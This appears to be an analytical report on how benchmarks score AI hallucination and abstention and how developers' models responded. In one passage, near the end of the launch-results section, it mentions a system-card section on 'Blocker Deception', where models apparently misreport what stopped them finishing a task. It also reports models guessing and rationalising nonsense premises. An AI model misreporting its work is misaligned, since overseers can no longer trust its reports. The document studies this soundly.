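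Some tests of long replies already penalize faults. Doctors wrote a rubric for each of the 5,000 health conversations in OpenAI's HealthBench, and some rubric items carry negative points. A reply that earns 8 points but triggers an item worth −5 scores 3. This is close to deducting points for each false claim, which would suit biographies and other long answers, although a negative item can cover any fault the doctors chose to list. Artificial Analysis also runs HealthBench but reports it outside the Intelligence Index.

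BullshitBench contains 100 questions that sound plausible but make no sense, such as how switching from tabs to spaces in computer code will affect customer retention. It grades each reply as a clear objection, a partial objection or an acceptance of the premise, and rewards models for objecting. Peter Gostev, who works for Arena, the company behind Chatbot Arena, reported that GPT-5.5 objected about 45% of the time and the more expensive GPT-5.5 Pro about 35%. He suspects that reasoning models use the extra computation to rationalise the nonsense. An error penalty on ordinary exam questions would not detect a model's failure to object, because those questions have answers.

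Epoch AI began telling models to guess on SimpleQA Verified, the opposite of Artificial Analysis's change, but the two approaches would work well together. An operator could tell models to guess on tests meant to measure knowledge or skill, and use a test that penalises wrong answers to measure whether they decline to answer when unsure. It would also need some questions with no instruction about guessing, to find out what models do by default.

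## How AI developers have responded

Changing what Artificial Analysis's index rewards will affect how models answer only if developers change their models. Developers' statements about scoring, their publications and their models' behavior do not always match. In April 2026, OpenAI researchers repeated in *Nature* their case against rewarding guesses. That same month, OpenAI released GPT-5.5, which nearly always guessed when it could not answer a question correctly.

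### What developers say

OpenAI appears to be the only major developer that has publicly called for the main scoreboards to change. In a September 2025 post, it complained that accuracy-only results dominate both leaderboards and model cards, the documents in which developers describe a new model's abilities and risks. The complaint therefore covers OpenAI's own model cards. OpenAI also argued for the change because it expects more developers to adopt existing methods for reducing hallucination once scoreboards stop penalising models that use them.

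Anthropic, Google, xAI and Meta do not appear to have answered the proposal in public. IBM did reply, quoting Kate Soule, a product director for its Granite models. She agreed that the field puts accuracy above everything else and wanted better rewards and evaluations, but warned that a model that says "I don't know" to everything is not very useful. Soule expects some hallucinations to remain however models are scored, and wants extra software to check a model's statements against the source material. Such checks would help customers even if no benchmark changed.

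Developers' interest in rankings is easier to document than their views on scoring. Fortune's *Google shipped four Gemini Flash models in 106 days* (2026) reported that Meta's chief AI officer, Alexandr Wang, wrote "gemini who?" on X in the week that Meta's Muse Spark 1.3 overtook every Google model on the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index. Conffab's *State of the AI Model Landscape* (2026) records a talk in which a co-founder of Artificial Analysis said that Nvidia, Anthropic and Google had all cited the company's benchmarks around recent launches. OpenAI and Google have also let Artificial Analysis test models before release. Developers clearly want to rank highly on this index, so the 5% of it that rewards not hallucinating is more likely to influence them than a test that nobody uses to rank models.

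### What they publish at launch

OpenAI could have followed its own advice in its launch announcements without anyone else's consent. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-5.5* (2026) opens with a table of nine results on tasks such as command-line work, web research and advanced mathematics. Most are accuracy figures or pass rates, and one, GDPval, measures how often the model's work wins or ties in a comparison. None reports wrong answers separately from abstentions. The post mentions AA-Omniscience in a note listing the ten tests that then made up the Intelligence Index, but the opening table omits it.

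OpenAI launched GPT-6.2 Astra on 17 November 2026, and Google launched Gemini 4 Neon the next day. Newsroom America's *OpenAI Launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol, Claiming Frontier Performance at Lower Cost* (2026) and IBTimes UK's *OpenAI Launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol in ChatGPT Work* (2026) reported OpenAI's main results. Financial Express' *Google Gemini 4 Neon Launched* and Republic World's *Google Unveils Gemini 4 Neon AI Model* reported Google's. The table shows a selection of these results.

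| Model | Result the developer quoted | Kind of score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | Agents' Last Exam: 5.5 points ahead of Claude Fable 5.2 | Partial credit for multi-step work |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | Terminal-Bench-Science 0.1: 9 points ahead of GPT-6 Astra | Pass rate |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | AA-AnalystAgent: 62.5% | Share of questions right on all five attempts |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | Harvey LAB-AA v1.1: more than twice Claude Fable 5.2's pass rate | Pass rate, with zero for a material factual error |
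| Gemini 4 Neon | Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index: 61 | Composite, with 5% for non-hallucination |
| Gemini 4 Neon | Terminal-Bench 4.1: 65.2% | Pass rate |
| Gemini 4 Neon | FrontierCode 2.0: 46.2% | Tests and a rubric |
| Gemini 4 Neon | Fabrication rate: Google's lowest so far | Internal test |

None of these results shows how often a model declined to answer. The legal test, Harvey LAB-AA, comes closest to what critics of binary grading want because it heavily penalises made-up content, and OpenAI chose to advertise its result. Developers will evidently publicise results that depend on truthfulness when their models do well.

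AA-AnalystAgent, which tests models on quantitative questions about spreadsheets and reports, reduces the reward for luck in another way. Artificial Analysis' *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology* specifies 80 questions with five attempts at each, and a model gets credit for a question only if all five are right. A model that makes a fresh guess each time, with an even chance of being right, passes a question about 3% of the time. With a one-in-four chance, it passes about one question in a thousand. A wrong answer still scores no worse than an abstention, so a model has no reason to abstain, but guessing adds very little to its score. The rule is less effective if the model repeats the same guess on every attempt, because one lucky guess then makes all five right.

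Google's claim about fabrication is harder to assess. It is based on internal testing in Antigravity, Google's platform for coding agents, and neither Financial Express nor Republic World gives a number. Republic World describes the finding as Neon's "lowest rate of lies", although a fabricated result is not necessarily a lie. Google made similar claims about Gemini 4 Carbon in October. According to Tom's Hardware, Google said that Carbon had reduced unsupported claims by twice as much as Gemini 4 Argon and would leave an action undone rather than make up an answer.

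Outsiders cannot use such claims to compare Google's models with anyone else's, but the claims suggest that Google tracks fabrication during development, in a setting that no public leaderboard measures. OpenAI seems to track something related, since its *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026) has a section called "Blocker Deception", presumably about models that misreport what stopped them from finishing a task. Such misreporting is closer to the lying that MASK measures than to guessing.

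### AA-Omniscience from November 2025 to April 2026

AA-Omniscience is a more direct record of how models behave, because an outside company asks all of them the same questions. When the test came out, Artificial Analysis (2025) ranked Claude 4.1 Opus first on the net score because it hallucinated little. It placed ahead of GPT-5.1 and Grok 4, whose scores depended more on correct answers. Two days later, Gemini 3 Pro took first place on both accuracy and net score, with a hallucination rate of 88% (Artificial Analysis, *Gemini 3 Pro*, 2025). It guessed at most of the questions it could not answer correctly, but it answered enough correctly to rank first anyway. Its lead was much larger on accuracy than on the net score.

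The test became part of the Intelligence Index in January 2026. The table shows four models' scores on the original version of the test. *Independent AI testing authority turns from saturated knowledge benchmarks* gives the figures for the first two models. The last two columns are calculated from the others and could be off by about a point.

| Model | Right | Hallucination rate | Wrong, out of all questions | Net score |
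|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 54% | 88% | 40% | 14 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 43% | 58% | 33% | 10 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 53% | 50% | 24% | 30 |
| GPT-5.5 | 57% | 86% | 37% | 20 |

The hallucination rate is easy to misread. The article that supplies the first two rows describes it as wrong answers divided by all answers, which is impossible for Gemini 3 Pro because its 54% accuracy and 88% hallucination rate add up to more than 100%. Live in the Future's *GPT-5.5 Tops Every AI Benchmark* divided GPT-5.5's 86% hallucination rate by its 57% accuracy and concluded that the model gives about 1.5 false answers for every correct one, but the real ratio is about 0.65.

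Google made the largest change in February 2026. Artificial Analysis' *Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview* (2026) reported that the new model's hallucination rate was 38 points lower than its predecessor's, while its accuracy was about the same. For every hundred questions, it gave around 17 fewer wrong answers and about one fewer right answer. The consistency check in *Nature* was much less selective on SimpleQA, where it removed 10 of Gemini 3 Pro's right answers for every 19 wrong ones. The comparison is rough because the questions differ, but Google evidently found a way to make a model more cautious with hardly any loss of accuracy.

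Flat accuracy may also hide some progress. A model that stops guessing loses the answers it got right by luck, so if its accuracy stays the same, it probably answers slightly more questions correctly without guessing. Non-hallucination then had a 6.25% weight in the Intelligence Index, so the improvement was worth about 2.4 points. Without it, Gemini 3.1 Pro would probably still have come first, but its four-point lead over Claude Opus 4.6 would have been much smaller.

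A better score on short factual questions does not guarantee better behaviour on other tasks. In The Decoder's own fact-checking test, reported in *Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview tops Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index*, Gemini 3.1 Pro verified only about a quarter of the statements, fewer than Gemini 3 Pro had. This was an initial, informal test of a different skill, so it does not contradict the AA-Omniscience result.

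xAI went further in March. Its Grok 4.20 Beta had a hallucination rate of 22%, a record at the time according to The Decoder's *Grok 4.20 trails Gemini and GPT-5.4 by a wide margin*. By late April a second version had lowered it to 17%, on the results page of Artificial Analysis. But Grok 4.20 scored only 48 on the Intelligence Index, against 57 for GPT-5.4, whose hallucination rate was 89% in Stanford HAI's chart. That enormous difference in hallucination was worth only about four index points. Without it, Grok would have trailed by about 13 points instead of nine.

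A low hallucination rate is not much of an achievement for a model that knows very little. In June 2026 the lowest rate on Artificial Analysis's page was 1%, for MiniCPM5-1B, a tiny model that must have declined or only partly answered nearly every question it did not get right. This fits OpenAI's remark in 2025 that a small model can find it easier to know its limits. A model that knows no Māori can decline a question in Māori, while a model that knows some has to judge how sure it is. Some very low figures also look like mistakes. In March, Artificial Analysis listed Claude 4.1 Opus at 0%, although the launch article had ranked that model first and said that even the best models were right only slightly more often than wrong.

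### GPT-5.5 and the size of the penalty

GPT-5.5 is the best evidence for the view that a hallucination test with a small weight will be outweighed. Artificial Analysis' *OpenAI's GPT-5.5 is the new leading AI model* (2026) reported that GPT-5.5 led Claude Opus 4.7 and Gemini 3.1 Pro by three points on the Intelligence Index, even though its hallucination rate was 86%, compared with 36% for Claude Opus 4.7 and 50% for Gemini 3.1 Pro.

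A fairly small weight would have been enough to change the winner. If non-hallucination had made up about 12% of the index instead of 6.25%, with everything else reduced in proportion, Opus 4.7 would have tied with GPT-5.5. Because the published scores are rounded, the weight needed for a tie could be anywhere from about 10% to 13%. The case therefore supports the claim that hallucination tests carried too little weight in April 2026, but not the stronger claim that only rescoring the other tests could have made a difference.

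The Decoder thought GPT-5.5 looked more like a step backward on admitting uncertainty. It did badly compared with its rivals, but no worse than its predecessor, GPT-5.4. Artificial Analysis found that GPT-5.5 beat GPT-5.4 by 14 points on the net score, mostly through better knowledge, with a modest improvement in hallucination. That gap and GPT-5.4's hallucination rate of 89% imply that GPT-5.4 got about 50% of the questions right and 44% wrong. Both models therefore gave a full answer, right or wrong, to about 94% of the questions, so GPT-5.5 made fewer errors almost entirely because it knew more.

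OpenAI probably knew how to make GPT-5.5 decline more questions, since its small GPT-5 model had left about half of the SimpleQA questions unanswered the year before. The comparison is imperfect because SimpleQA is a different test and a small model has more to be unsure about. OpenAI may have judged that customers who use GPT-5.5 for coding and office work would rather get an attempt than no answer, or it may have treated this as a low priority. The published results don't show which explanation is right.

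### Gemini 4 Carbon and the revised test

When Artificial Analysis revised the test in October 2026, it removed questions that had become too easy, so most models score lower on the new version. Scores from the two versions therefore can't be compared to tell whether Gemini 4 Carbon hallucinates less than Gemini 3.1 Pro did. Current models can be compared with each other, and at the start of November Artificial Analysis ranked Gemini 4 Carbon first with a net score of 54, followed by Claude Opus 5.5 with 48 and Claude Fable 5.1 with 46.

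Carbon's net score and its hallucination rate of 11% imply that it got about 59% of the questions right and 5% wrong. Fable 5.1 got 68% right and about 22% wrong, so it would have ranked well ahead on accuracy alone. Carbon is the better model only for people who think a wrong answer does more than about half as much harm as a right answer does good, but most people who rely on factual answers probably think so.

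Carbon also led the Intelligence Index when it came out, one point ahead of Opus 5.5. Hallucination has only a small weight in the index, but it probably decided first place. Opus 5.5 got 66% right at its second-highest setting. If it did about as well at the highest setting, its net score implies a hallucination rate of around 53%. If Carbon had hallucinated at that rate and nothing else had changed, it would have scored about two points lower and lost the lead.

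Carbon soon lost the lead. When Google launched Neon, it advertised the model as third, with a score of 61. GPT-6.2 Astra was second.

Google's four models show that a developer can make a very knowledgeable model cautious without losing much of what it knows, but neither pair shows accuracy and caution improving together. From Gemini 3 Pro to Gemini 3.1 Pro, caution improved while accuracy stayed about the same. From Argon to Carbon, which Google released about two weeks apart, accuracy improved but caution declined. Argon had the lowest hallucination rate on the list, at 4%, but its net score was below the top three, so it can have answered at most about 48% of the questions correctly. Carbon answered at least ten more questions in every hundred correctly, and its hallucination rate was seven points higher.

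### Why the models moved in different directions

The timing makes it plausible that the index influenced Google. Artificial Analysis published the test in November 2025 and added it to the index in January. Google released a far more cautious model in February. But Google may have begun that work before the test existed, or in response to customer complaints. Bad publicity from an 88% hallucination rate could also have prompted the change, even if the test had never been added to the index.

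OpenAI, Google and xAI all competed on the same index, but Google and xAI sharply reduced guessing, while OpenAI barely changed it between GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.5. The index may still have influenced all three companies in the same direction, with other priorities determining how much each one changed.

Model size also changed. Artificial Analysis has found that accuracy on this test correlates closely with model size, and suspected that Gemini 3 Pro was much larger than its competitors. A larger model stores more facts, regardless of its developer's views on abstention. The products also have different purposes. Tom's Hardware suggested that a low hallucination score could become a selling point with governments and institutions, which would give a company a reason to reduce guessing even without a leaderboard.

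Changes in a leaderboard's weights provide little evidence of whether developers respond to its incentives. Artificial Analysis cut the weight of non-hallucination in June 2026, and the rise in Claude Opus 5's hallucination rate came a month later, but Anthropic had probably finished most of the model's training by the time of the cut.

A developer could learn much more by continuing the training of one partly trained model in two ways, choosing between candidate versions by plain accuracy in one case and by a score that penalises wrong answers in the other. If the two finished models guessed about equally often in ordinary conversations, benchmark scoring would matter less than Kalai and his co-authors believe. Companies routinely run such comparisons when they choose training methods, so the cost would be modest, but they seldom publish the results.
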